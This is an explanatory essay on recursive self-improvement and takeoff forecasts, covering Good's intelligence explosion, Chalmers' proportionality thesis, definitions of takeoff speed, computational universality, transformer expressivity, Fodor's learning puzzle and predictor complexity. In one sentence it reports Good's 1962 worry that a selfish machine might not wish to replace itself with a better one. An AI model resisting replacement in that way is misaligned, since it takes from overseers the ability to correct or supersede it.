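# Whether general artificial intelligence would improve itself without limit, and what the answer means for takeoff forecasts

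## The question and the ideas it rests on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, until machine ability far exceeds human ability. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the process would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected such a machine before the year 2000.

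The idea had precedents. Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to a 1959 paper by Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good sketched how it might happen. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more on one with that of a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good also considered that the plan might fail because machines might excel at retrieving information and translating languages but remain uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, but gave little argument for this.

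The famous 1965 passage is only a few lines long and leaves most of its assumptions unstated. The full argument, including the assumptions needed to predict unlimited and very fast improvement, is as follows.

1. A few simple, general operations, combined and repeated, can represent anything that a human mind can represent.
2. A machine built from such operations can reach human-level general intelligence, which includes skill at designing machines.
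3. That machine can find changes that make a better machine, and something in the process can reliably tell better from worse.
4. No ceiling stops the improvement near the human level or, in the strongest version, at any level.
5. Each improvement makes the next one easier to reach, or at least no harder, so the gains do not dwindle.
6. Nothing outside the machine's own ability, such as the supply of chips or the length of experiments, holds each round to a human pace.

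If the claims about representation, general ability and finding better designs are true, the result is a machine that improves. They do not settle how far it improves, which depends on the ceiling, or how quickly, which depends on whether each gain helps produce the next and on what each round has to wait for. One can accept the early steps without accepting the later ones. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human general intelligence, and disputes only that its growth would then keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude.

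The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), put Good's reasoning into a stricter form. In his version, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and soon after that superintelligence. He defined superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the last step, but only if more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers named this assumption the proportionality thesis and called it the most crucial one in the argument.

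For Chalmers, the thesis only has to hold for a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred, provided that those steps add up to superintelligence. By "soon," Chalmers meant within decades. So Good's conclusion could come true even if self-improvement has a limit and takes decades rather than weeks.

### What "general" means

General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Forecasters often use an economic test instead. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count a system as generally intelligent if it performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Forecast dates depend heavily on the test chosen. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines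 that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

Some critics reject the notion of general intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that all intelligence is specialised, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied with an example about coins in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does well only on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule learns from the flips, giving heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. Within a few hundred flips it does about as well as the first rule on that coin, and it does well on most other coins too. A person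 does better still when the flips repeat the sequence heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while the person spots the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty.

None of these learners would beat chance in a world without patterns, but the real world has patterns. Yudkowsky's example answers the theorem and makes generality a matter of degree, but it doesn't establish how much generality a machine needs before it can design its own successor.

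The word "general" also matters because a machine could get better and better at programming while its other abilities stayed the same. Chalmers pointed out that an explosion in one ability raises others only to the extent that they are correlated with it, and that a correlation found in people may not hold in machines. He thought scientific ability might well rise too, but was more doubtful about happiness.

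### What the "self" is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. In one tradition, the term refers more narrowly to a single program that rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a system that would start such a process. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement, which increases a system's capacity to improve, from ordinary tuning, which only raises its performance at a task. The strictest version is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial.

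The other meaning is a line of successors, in which one system helps design the next. The new system may share none of the old one's code, and people may do much of the work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term in this wide sense, which covers an AI that improves its own files or builds an entirely new system, with people doing anything from nearly all of the work to none of it. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun on a small scale, since AI now helps write the code for new AI systems. Good had both versions in mind. His 1965 paper describes later machines that ultraintelligent machines will design. In his 1962 essay, he worries that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggests letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

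The choice of meaning affects the argument in two ways. It changes how long a round of improvement takes, since a program that edits the software around a fixed model can finish a round in seconds, while a successor that needs fresh training may take months. It also determines what counts as outside help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system, including its human researchers. In that model, the loop can pass on most of its possible gains while people still do a substantial share of the work, as long as they check and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. If the system is defined as the program alone, those same people become outside help that the program depends on. A company could therefore truthfully describe the same facts as "the system improves itself" or "the system cannot improve without us".

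### Three questions in one

People often ask whether machine improvement is open-ended or bounded, as though that were a single question. It runs together at least three.

- Can the system, in principle, represent and learn anything?
- Can it keep improving without new data, experiments or human judgement from outside?
- Does the improvement ever stop, and if so, at what height?

A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. A laboratory builds a program that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and lets it rewrite itself. The program keeps a rewrite only if the new version solves more of 10,000 engineering problems whose answers the laboratory already has. After sixty rewrites it solves all 10,000. No later version can score higher, so improvement stops, even though the program can still carry out the same range of computations. The engineers then start writing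 harder problems and building the program's proposed designs to see which ones break. The program begins improving again, surpasses the best human engineer, and continues to improve for some years. It levels off far above any person's ability when the laboratory's computers run out of memory.

This program can represent anything in principle, but it cannot improve for long on its own, and its improvement stops at a very high level of capability. There are facts that could support calling it either open-ended or bounded.

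The literature has the same ambiguity. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates "bounded self-refinement" from open-ended self-improvement, and sorts systems by what they improve and who validates the improvement. It concludes that loops that refine a system's answers work reliably when grounded in an external signal. It also concludes that no one can yet automatically verify the judgements that would make a loop self-sufficient, such as what to work on and what counts as better. These conclusions mainly address the question about outside help. An editor's note beneath Good's 1962 essay raised a similar doubt, suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage in some very hard fields because they draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

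The ceiling on self-improvement is a separate question, and its height matters more than whether it exists. Good thought a ceiling below the level of gifted people was unlikely. Chalmers accepted that physics sets some limit but argued that human brains are probably nowhere near it. These views are compatible, because a process limited by physics can still far surpass every human.

The speed of improvement is also a separate question from whether improvement has a limit. If the imaginary laboratory learned to test a design in an hour instead of a month, the program would reach the same ceiling much sooner. Forethought uses growth curves to show that capability can rise faster than exponentially over a very large range and still flatten out. Conversely, a system that gained a small fixed amount every century would have no ceiling, but its progress would be too slow for anyone alive to notice.

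### What counts as a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The definition doesn't include an upper limit on AI ability. AI must be able to improve far enough past human level to reach the end point, but how much further it could improve doesn't affect the speed of takeoff.

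Other forecasts also measure takeoff in calendar time but use different start and end points. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones that includes the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence. A report from the funder Open Philanthropy measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. This period ends about where Bostrom's begins. The report's median for it is about three years, and its best guess for the next period, from full automation to superintelligence, is less than one year. That estimate depends heavily on compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Two people who forecast takeoffs of "three years" and "under a year" may hold the same view but be measuring different periods.

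Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of definition, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) If output rose from 100 to 200 over four years and then to 400 the next year, the takeoff would be slow, even though the four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's growth in any year of recent decades. If output instead grew by 3% a year and then doubled in a single year, the takeoff would be fast.

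"Slow" here means that the change is gradual enough to be visible in the economy before the most disruptive phase. It implies little about the date or the duration. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* explains that its writer had long misread the word as a claim about calendar time, and came to expect, weakly, that a smooth takeoff would take less time on average than an abrupt one.

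AI Impacts looked for precedents by checking whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. On those figures, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no parallel in the past five thousand years. The data are sparse, though, and both cases rest on estimates for periods without economic records.

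Christiano's test is attractive because output is easier to measure than intelligence, but the two can grow at different rates. Open Philanthropy warns that AI capabilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks delay most of the effect on output. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, another forum post, describes the opposite case, in which engineers see AI improve gradually but output figures show a sudden jump. This happens because the part of the economy that AI drives grows steadily from a tiny base, barely changing the total for years before it overtakes everything else.

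## What a few simple operations can represent

In AI research, the best-known version of the argument's first claim, about representation, is the physical symbol system hypothesis. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon set it out in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds patterns (symbols), joins them into larger structures (expressions), and has processes that create, copy, change and destroy those expressions. An ordinary computer qualifies. Newell and Simon held that such a system has all the means it needs for general intelligent action, and that anything generally intelligent will turn out to be one.

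They offered this as an empirical hypothesis, comparable to the biological doctrine that living things consist of cells, and not as a theorem. They used "sufficient" to mean that a big enough symbol system could, with further organisation, show general intelligence. The hypothesis does not specify what that organisation consists of or how long it would take to find.

The claim about representation is easy to defend, because logicians had shown decades earlier that a system needs only a few simple operations to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. This property is called universality.

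### Two rules that can compute anything

Combinatory logic, which Moses Schönfinkel and Haskell Curry developed in the early twentieth century, needs only two operations, S and K. Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, proposes that something like them might lie beneath human concepts, much as machine code lies beneath a word processor. The rules are:

```
K x y   = x
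S x y z = x z (y z)
```

Writing two terms side by side means applying the first to the second. K takes two inputs and returns the first. S takes three inputs, applies each of the first two to the third, and then applies the first result to the second.

The rules mention no numbers, no "if", and no true or false. To get truth values out of them, one looks for two expressions that behave as truth values should. The job of a truth value is to choose between alternatives: "true" picks the first and "false" picks the second. Let K stand for true and S K for false. Then true picks a in a single step:

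```
K a b  →  a
```

Evaluating False takes two steps. The first uses the S rule, with K as x, a as y and b as z. The second uses the K rule, which discards the term in brackets.

```
S K a b  →  K b (a b)
         →  b
```

The rest of elementary logic follows. "If p then a, otherwise b" is simply p a b. "Not p" is p (S K) K, which yields false when p is true and true when p is false. "P and q" is p q (S K). K means "true" only because of how it acts on the other expressions, and a different choice would work as well. Piantadosi, for example, uses K K for true and K for false, with matching definitions of "and", "or" and "not", and gets the same logic.

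Variables are unnecessary too. Piantadosi writes the function f(x) = x + 1 without an x, as S + (K 1). When this expression is applied to 7, the S rule gives + 7 (K 1 7), and the K rule turns that into + 7 1, which is 8. The two operations put the 7 where x would have been. Any program in a language such as Python has an equivalent made of only S and K.

Other simple systems can represent as much as this pair. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives several examples, including universal Turing machines with fewer than two dozen rules. Another is Rule 110, a row of black and white squares in which eight rules determine each square's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Some universal systems need only one operation.

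Piantadosi also wrote Churiso, a program that learns in this language by searching for S and K expressions that reproduce a few given facts. From the order of the first few counting words, it found a "successor" operation that keeps producing new numbers forever. In another test, it was given facts about which magnetic poles attract which, and then told that an unknown object attracts a known negative pole. It gave the object the same expression as the positive poles, and so predicted how the object would behave towards everything else.

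These are real generalisations from very little data, but the problems are tiny and the search takes a lot of computation. Churiso tries candidate expressions in order of length, starting with the shortest. If each of 20 symbols has 100 candidates, and no shortcut rules any out, there are 10^40 combinations to search. As Piantadosi writes, "The capacity to represent anything is, of course, not enough." A learner must also find the right representation for what it has observed.

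Being able to compute anything doesn't automatically give a system a readable description of its own parts, which is a problem for a program meant to rewrite itself. No expression made of S and K can take two other expressions and decide whether they are the same. A program can compare them if they are encoded, for instance as numbers, but something has to encode them first.

### What a transformer can compute

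Current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the network passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers whose internal numbers have a number of digits that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. They proved that a single pass through such a network can solve only problems in the class TC0, which are those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if the circuits may get wider as the input gets longer.

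Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists a series of swaps between cups. Each swap acts on the result of the one before. If TC0 is smaller than the next standard class up, as most complexity theorists believe, no single pass can find the ball for lists of every length. A given network might track the ball through twenty swaps but not two thousand.

The model can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it produces becomes part of the input to the next pass, so it can note the ball's position after each swap and handle one swap at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on how many steps the model may take. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can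 handle any task that, like the cups, needs only a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), the same two researchers showed that a transformer can also solve the cups problem if its depth grows as the logarithm of the input length. Doubling the number of swaps then requires only a fixed number of additional layers.

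In 2024, Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini wrote 2,027 text-rewriting rules that together simulate a universal Turing machine, and found a prompt with which a commercial model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, applied every rule correctly. With that prompt and an unlimited supply of text to work on, the model is a universal computer without further training.

So language models that can write out their work have the representational power the argument requires. Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs show what some setting of a network's weights could do, but training may never reach that setting. The Gemini result is limited in a different way because people wrote the program, a set of 2,027 rules, and the model only ran it.

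### Fodor's puzzle about learning

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued from 1975 onwards that a system cannot learn anything fundamentally new if its basic operations fix what it can express. Rule and Piantadosi reconstruct his reasoning as follows.

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about it and test them against experience.
2. The learner has to state each hypothesis in terms that it already has.
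3. If those terms can express the concept, the learner could already have thought it, and discovers only that it fits the facts.
4. If they cannot, the learner cannot state the hypothesis, so it can never test it.
5. Learning therefore never increases what a mind can express.

In a typical experiment, people see coloured shapes and work out that a "dax" is anything small or red. They already had the concepts "small", "red" and "or". Rule and Piantadosi point out that the same reasoning applies to neural networks, because a network's design fixes the possible settings of its weights and training only selects among them.

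In 1981 Fodor argued that hardly any everyday concept can be defined in simpler terms, so nearly all of them must be innate, including, notoriously, "carburettor". In 2008 he denied that people learn even composite concepts. He argued that a learner must already be able to think "green or triangular" to test the hypothesis that the "green or triangular" things are the ones that are green or triangular.

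The psychologist Susan Carey replied with a case study of how children learn to count. At first a child recites "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. The child then matches the first few words to small sets of objects, which even infants can keep track of, and eventually infers that each word on the list stands for one more than the last. Carey held that the resulting number concepts go beyond anything innate. Georges Rey, a philosopher, objected that children must already have had the raw ability to express those concepts in order to make that inference. On Rey's view, Carey had explained how a mind's working powers grow, but this growth did not expand what the mind could in principle express. Carey thought this made the claim of innateness empty, since nobody denies that people are born with the potential to acquire the concepts they later acquire.

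*The Child as Hacker* (2020), by Joshua Rule, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Piantadosi, compares a learner to a programmer who keeps improving a body of code. The programmer fixes errors, writes reusable functions, and makes the code faster or tidier. These changes don't let the programming language express anything it couldn't express before, but they greatly increase what the programmer can get done in a given time.

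Rule and Piantadosi's later paper uses universality to argue against Fodor, who pictured a mind with weak basic operations and unlimited resources. Rule and Piantadosi think people instead have universal operations and tight limits on memory and time. A universal mind cannot gain expressive power, so learning must consist in something else.

A mind with limited memory can extend the range of concepts it can form by naming chunks of symbols. If it can combine at most five symbols at once, it cannot directly form a concept that takes six. But if it first builds two chunks of three symbols and names each one, it can combine the two names to form the six-symbol concept. A long chain of such chunks can lead to thoughts that the mind could not have assembled without them.

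Rule and Piantadosi also treat having a concept as a matter of degree. Let T be the information needed to specify a concept, and R the information the learner still needs from outside to represent it. The degree of possession is T − R. They illustrate this with a family of word processors, all of which have a keyboard and so can produce any text. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information. With a plain word processor, the typist must supply nearly all of it. With a button that prints the whole book, the typist supplies almost nothing. With nineteen unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the typist must supply only the order of the chapters, which takes about 57 bits. With a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi print 36,316 because they use natural logarithms for the sentences and base-2 logarithms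 for the chapters.) All four machines can produce the same texts, but they differ greatly in how much of *The Hobbit* they already contain.

This weakens Fodor's argument a good deal. If thoughts are computations, "carburettor" must have some description in simple operations, even if no dictionary definition exists, and a learner can build up to it. But this reply assumes that the mind is a computation and that it is a universal one. The main evidence for the second assumption is that people can learn to operate universal systems such as Rule 110. A person doing so for long needs pen and paper, so the universality is partly due to those tools.

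Fodor's narrower claim, that learning does not enlarge what a universal system could express in principle, also holds. Rule and Piantadosi accept that pointing to the inner structure of concepts does not answer the 2008 version of his argument, so they change what counts as having a concept. That seems right, but it leaves another difficulty. On their measure, a learner that starts with only universal operations needs about as much outside information as the concept itself contains. Universality guarantees that the right expression exists but does not help a mind or machine find it, which takes knowledge and a good method of search.

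### Whether universality makes minds equal

Some writers go much further and conclude from universality that no possible mind could be superior in kind to a human one. The physicist David Deutsch defended this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can in principle come to understand anything that anyone can explain. If an alien or machine had an explanation that no human could grasp, the obstacle would have to be either a shortage of speed and memory, which people can make up for with computers and notebooks, or a kind of thinking that human brains cannot carry out. Deutsch holds that universality rules out the second possibility, because a universal computer can carry out any kind of computation.

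Computational universality alone cannot show that people are universal explainers. A laptop is a universal computer, but it explains nothing. Deutsch accepts this, and has argued that AI lacks the right program, which nobody will write without a better theory of how people create explanations. Universality shows that a person with enough paper could run a superior mind's program step by step, but not that the person would understand the result.

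Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gives a more qualified answer to a related question. He uses "universality" in his own sense, to mean a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He distinguishes this from human-level AI. People might build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine might build another, even if neither the people nor the machine could build anything more intelligent.

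Hall gives three reasons to doubt that such a level exists. First, crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each stops at a clear limit, and adult humans also settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Second, AI programs that were meant to learn without limit, such as Eurisko, stopped making progress. Third, a learner relies on a set of assumptions, called its inductive bias, to generalise from few examples. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but narrower, so a learner quick enough to be useful may have to be limited in what it can learn.

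On the other side, Hall cites Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that provably finds any computable regularity in a sequence of symbols. No machine can carry it out in full, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations. He also points to evolution, which could have stalled at single cells but did not, and to the wide gap between humans and chimpanzees, whose genes are nearly the same. He finds the example of science most convincing. Individual scientists forget, grow set in their ways and die, but the scientific community has repeatedly abandoned its basic assumptions and shows no sign of a limit to what it can learn.

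From this, Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible and that the scientific community is an example of it. He speculates that the threshold lies near the ability of a research scientist, which he puts at an IQ of about 140, and that an average individual may fall just short. A very fast machine with an IQ of 100 might then do a great deal of work without ever improving itself much. Hall therefore expected a slower takeoff than others did, because AI would have to reach the level of a whole community of research scientists before the feedback could begin.

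The scientific community is a weak example, though, because a few centuries of progress would look the same whether there were no ceiling or a distant one. Science also constantly draws on new observations, instruments and recruits, so we can learn little from its record about what a program could achieve by rewriting itself in isolation. Hall's argument is stronger as a reply to the claim that every learner gets trapped by its own assumptions. A community can try many sets of assumptions at once and keep whichever fits the part of the world it is studying, and a group of differing AI systems could do the same.

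Even if Deutsch and Hall are right, minds that are equal in kind can differ vastly in what they achieve. Hall expected computers to become a thousand times faster within ten years of the arrival of human-level software. He calculated that the software could then take a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours, and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Hall described the difference between such a machine and a person as one of quantity, but people competing with the machine would still be at a great disadvantage.

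Efficiency can matter even more than raw speed. Suppose two programs must put twenty names in alphabetical order. One tries every possible order until it finds the right one. There are about 2.4 billion billion orders, so at a billion a second it could need 77 years. The other repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones and needs at most 69 comparisons. Both programs give the same answer, and either could run on any universal computer. A more intelligent mind may likewise differ from a less intelligent one by having better methods, and universality places no limit on how large that difference can be. Takeoff forecasts are about time, so they depend on these differences in efficiency, which universality does not cover.

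### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI debated the same issue in public. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had said in an interview that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised for the physical world and for dealing with other people, and that machines easily beat people at tasks such as chess. In his view, people seem general to themselves only because they never think of the problems they cannot handle.

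Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, because of the "no free lunch" theorem. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and today's large AI models as approximations to Turing machines. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

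LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, but said that such a person is hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems. He compared this with a two-layer neural network, which can in theory approximate any function but would have to be impossibly large for most interesting ones.

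LeCun also calculated that brains can implement only a vanishingly small share of the possible ways to sort visual inputs into "yes" and "no". The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them. A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 bits, takes at most 3.2 × 10^15 bits to specify, so brains can implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of those ways.

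The arithmetic is right, but it sets a standard that nothing could meet. Almost all of those functions are patternless lists of answers, and a computer the size of a galaxy could not store one of them. As with Yudkowsky's coins, a learner should be judged on the patterns that the world contains. LeCun's point about efficiency is stronger, and Hassabis's reply did not refute it. Both agree that people are universal given enough time and paper, but they disagree about whether that is a good reason to call people general. The word has not become clearer with use. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" has slipped since the days when only technical papers used it.

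Forecasts of self-improvement depend more on how efficient human thinking is than on whether we call it "general". If it is as inefficient as LeCun believes, a machine with better methods could do much better, even if it can represent nothing a person cannot. So LeCun, though sceptical of "general intelligence", may have more reason than Hassabis to expect machines to far surpass humans.

### The dispute over OpenCog

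When a machine's own program is written in a universal language, self-improvement can seem to follow. Commenters argued about this in 2014 under *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong. They were discussing OpenCog, an open-source project that aimed at general intelligence by combining many narrower AI techniques. OpenCog keeps its knowledge and its programs in one shared hypergraph, a network in which a single link can join any number of points.

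One commenter saw this shared language as the project's most important contribution. The system keeps inputs, outputs and procedures in the same structure, which it can read and alter, much as the programming language Lisp treats code as data. An otherwise narrow program could then inspect and change itself to cope with problems its makers never foresaw. The commenter thought this ability was most of what separated general AI from narrow AI.

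The critics replied that representing code as data is trivial, and that the hard part is getting a machine to reason about code. Lisp had represented code as data for decades without producing general intelligence. One critic added that many common machine-learning methods could already represent almost anything, yet they had not replaced programmers. Without good techniques for choosing changes, a program that edits its own source code is likely to break itself.

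A system may be able to prove that some changes to its core reasoning are improvements, despite Rice's theorem. Under that theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour. One objector inferred that a system could never prove such changes were improvements, but another participant answered that the theorem implies only that some good changes have no proof. Like people, a program could look for a change that seems promising, try to prove that it is safe, and move on to another if the proof takes too long. It would miss many improvements this way but still find some.

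The enthusiast's best argument was a recipe for designing a small starting system, and it also had little to do with hypergraphs. The designer starts with a complete design for a human-level AI and keeps removing components that the remaining ones could recreate by themselves, until nothing more can be removed. The commenter had used this method to reach a design with about a dozen general methods of learning from examples, plus a language to link them. If such a system worked, the improvements would come from the learning methods and be recorded in the language.

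The sceptics were wrong about the timing. One of them said it would take at least twenty years for a machine to write code as well as a human programmer. Twelve years later, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The change came from neural networks that, after training on enormous amounts of human-written code, could propose programs worth trying. It did not come from a more expressive language. The agents write much of their code in Python, which could already express any computation in 2014, as Lisp could from around 1960.

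## What general ability needs beyond simple operations

A universal machine can represent the solution to any problem a computer can solve, but general ability also requires finding good solutions quickly. Some researchers think one compact learning method would be enough for this, while others think it takes many specialised parts or a vast stock of knowledge.

On paper, a compact method exists. AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and chooses actions. Before each action, it considers every program that would have produced all its observations and rewards so far in response to what it did. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI then takes the action that promises the most total reward, averaged over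 all these programs by weight. If it acts until step m, its rule for step t is:

```
a(t) = argmax   Σ   ...   max    Σ    [r(t) + ... + r(m)] · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))
        a(t)   x(t)       a(m)  x(m)                        q
```

Here a is an action, r is a reward, and x is an observation together with its reward. The last sum runs over every program q that turns the actions a(1) to a(m) into x(1) to x(m).

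AIXI can be defined in one line, but no computer can run it. Running it would require determining which programs will eventually produce their next output and which will run forever without doing so, and no procedure can determine this for every program.

### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

AIXI relies on prediction, but no real computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that no short program that a real computer could run can predict nearly as well for every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

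Legg's predictors read a string of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor counts as able to learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late that happens, and it may use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Predictors are programs too, so they have a complexity in the same sense. Suppose a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. Then, for some constant c that is the same for all n and all predictors:

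```
K(p) > n − c
```

The proof shows how to defeat any given predictor by running it at every step and writing down the opposite of its guess. For example, one predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie. It starts with a tie and guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. Now 1 is ahead, so it guesses 1, and the second digit is 0. That restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence, 101010..., is easy to continue, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong. A programmer could add a rule for alternating digits, but the same method would produce another sequence that defeats the new version.

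The program that writes the defeating sequence is the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Legg also showed that the bound is close to the complexity actually required, since a predictor only slightly more complex than n bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

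Under the theorem, a simple predictor can still learn many sequences that are far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that looks for repeating blocks will eventually learn a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever, although the shortest program for that sequence is about a million bits long. The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely slow to generate. Legg proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute for all large enough n.

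That predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. Guessing the 51st digit would take it about 5 × 10^30 steps, or some 160,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. A guarantee that a machine will eventually learn something is about as little use in practice as a guarantee that the machine can represent it.

A simple learner can escape the theorem's limit on simple predictors by taking in data, but only if the data come from outside the sequence it is predicting, because Legg already allows the predictor to read the sequence's whole past. A short training program, together with what it retains from reading a trillion words, is a very complex predictor, and the bound applies to the combination. So a powerful predictor must contain a lot of information, but its designers need not write that information themselves. Both people who expect a simple learning algorithm and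 people who think ability is mostly accumulated knowledge can accept this.

For any consistent formal system, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can prove within the system that a given predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity, even if it does. Legg put this level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system. He also concluded that anyone looking for more general predictors than that, whether a person or a machine, has to rely mainly on experiment.

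### The case for a simple core

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that generality is all or nothing, in that a system either has a mechanism for building and using new abstractions of any kind or lacks one. People group a long run of chess moves into a strategy and a mass of traders into a market, and these abstractions follow rules of their own. No mind can hold a full model of its world, so it has to work with abstractions, and it cannot know in advance what the next kind will be like. Ruthenis compares this ability to universality, where a system that falls just short of the requirements is far weaker than one that meets them.

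Universal systems can still differ enormously in what they achieve, so crossing the threshold may change very little in practice. Ruthenis partly allows for this, since a newly general system might devote little computing power to its general mechanism, or let older habits override it, and its visible abilities would then lag behind. But an outside observer could not then tell a weak general system from a strong narrow one, which makes the claim of a threshold hard to test.

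In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to anticipate future AI, makes the more concrete prediction that researchers will discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte for the entire body. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, and they can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot without evolving further.

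Byrnes infers that a machine with a similar algorithm would not need each skill to be engineered separately. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train it from scratch to human level. He expects perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research between its first impressive results and superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which language models keep developing, the same gap takes millions of person-years of research.

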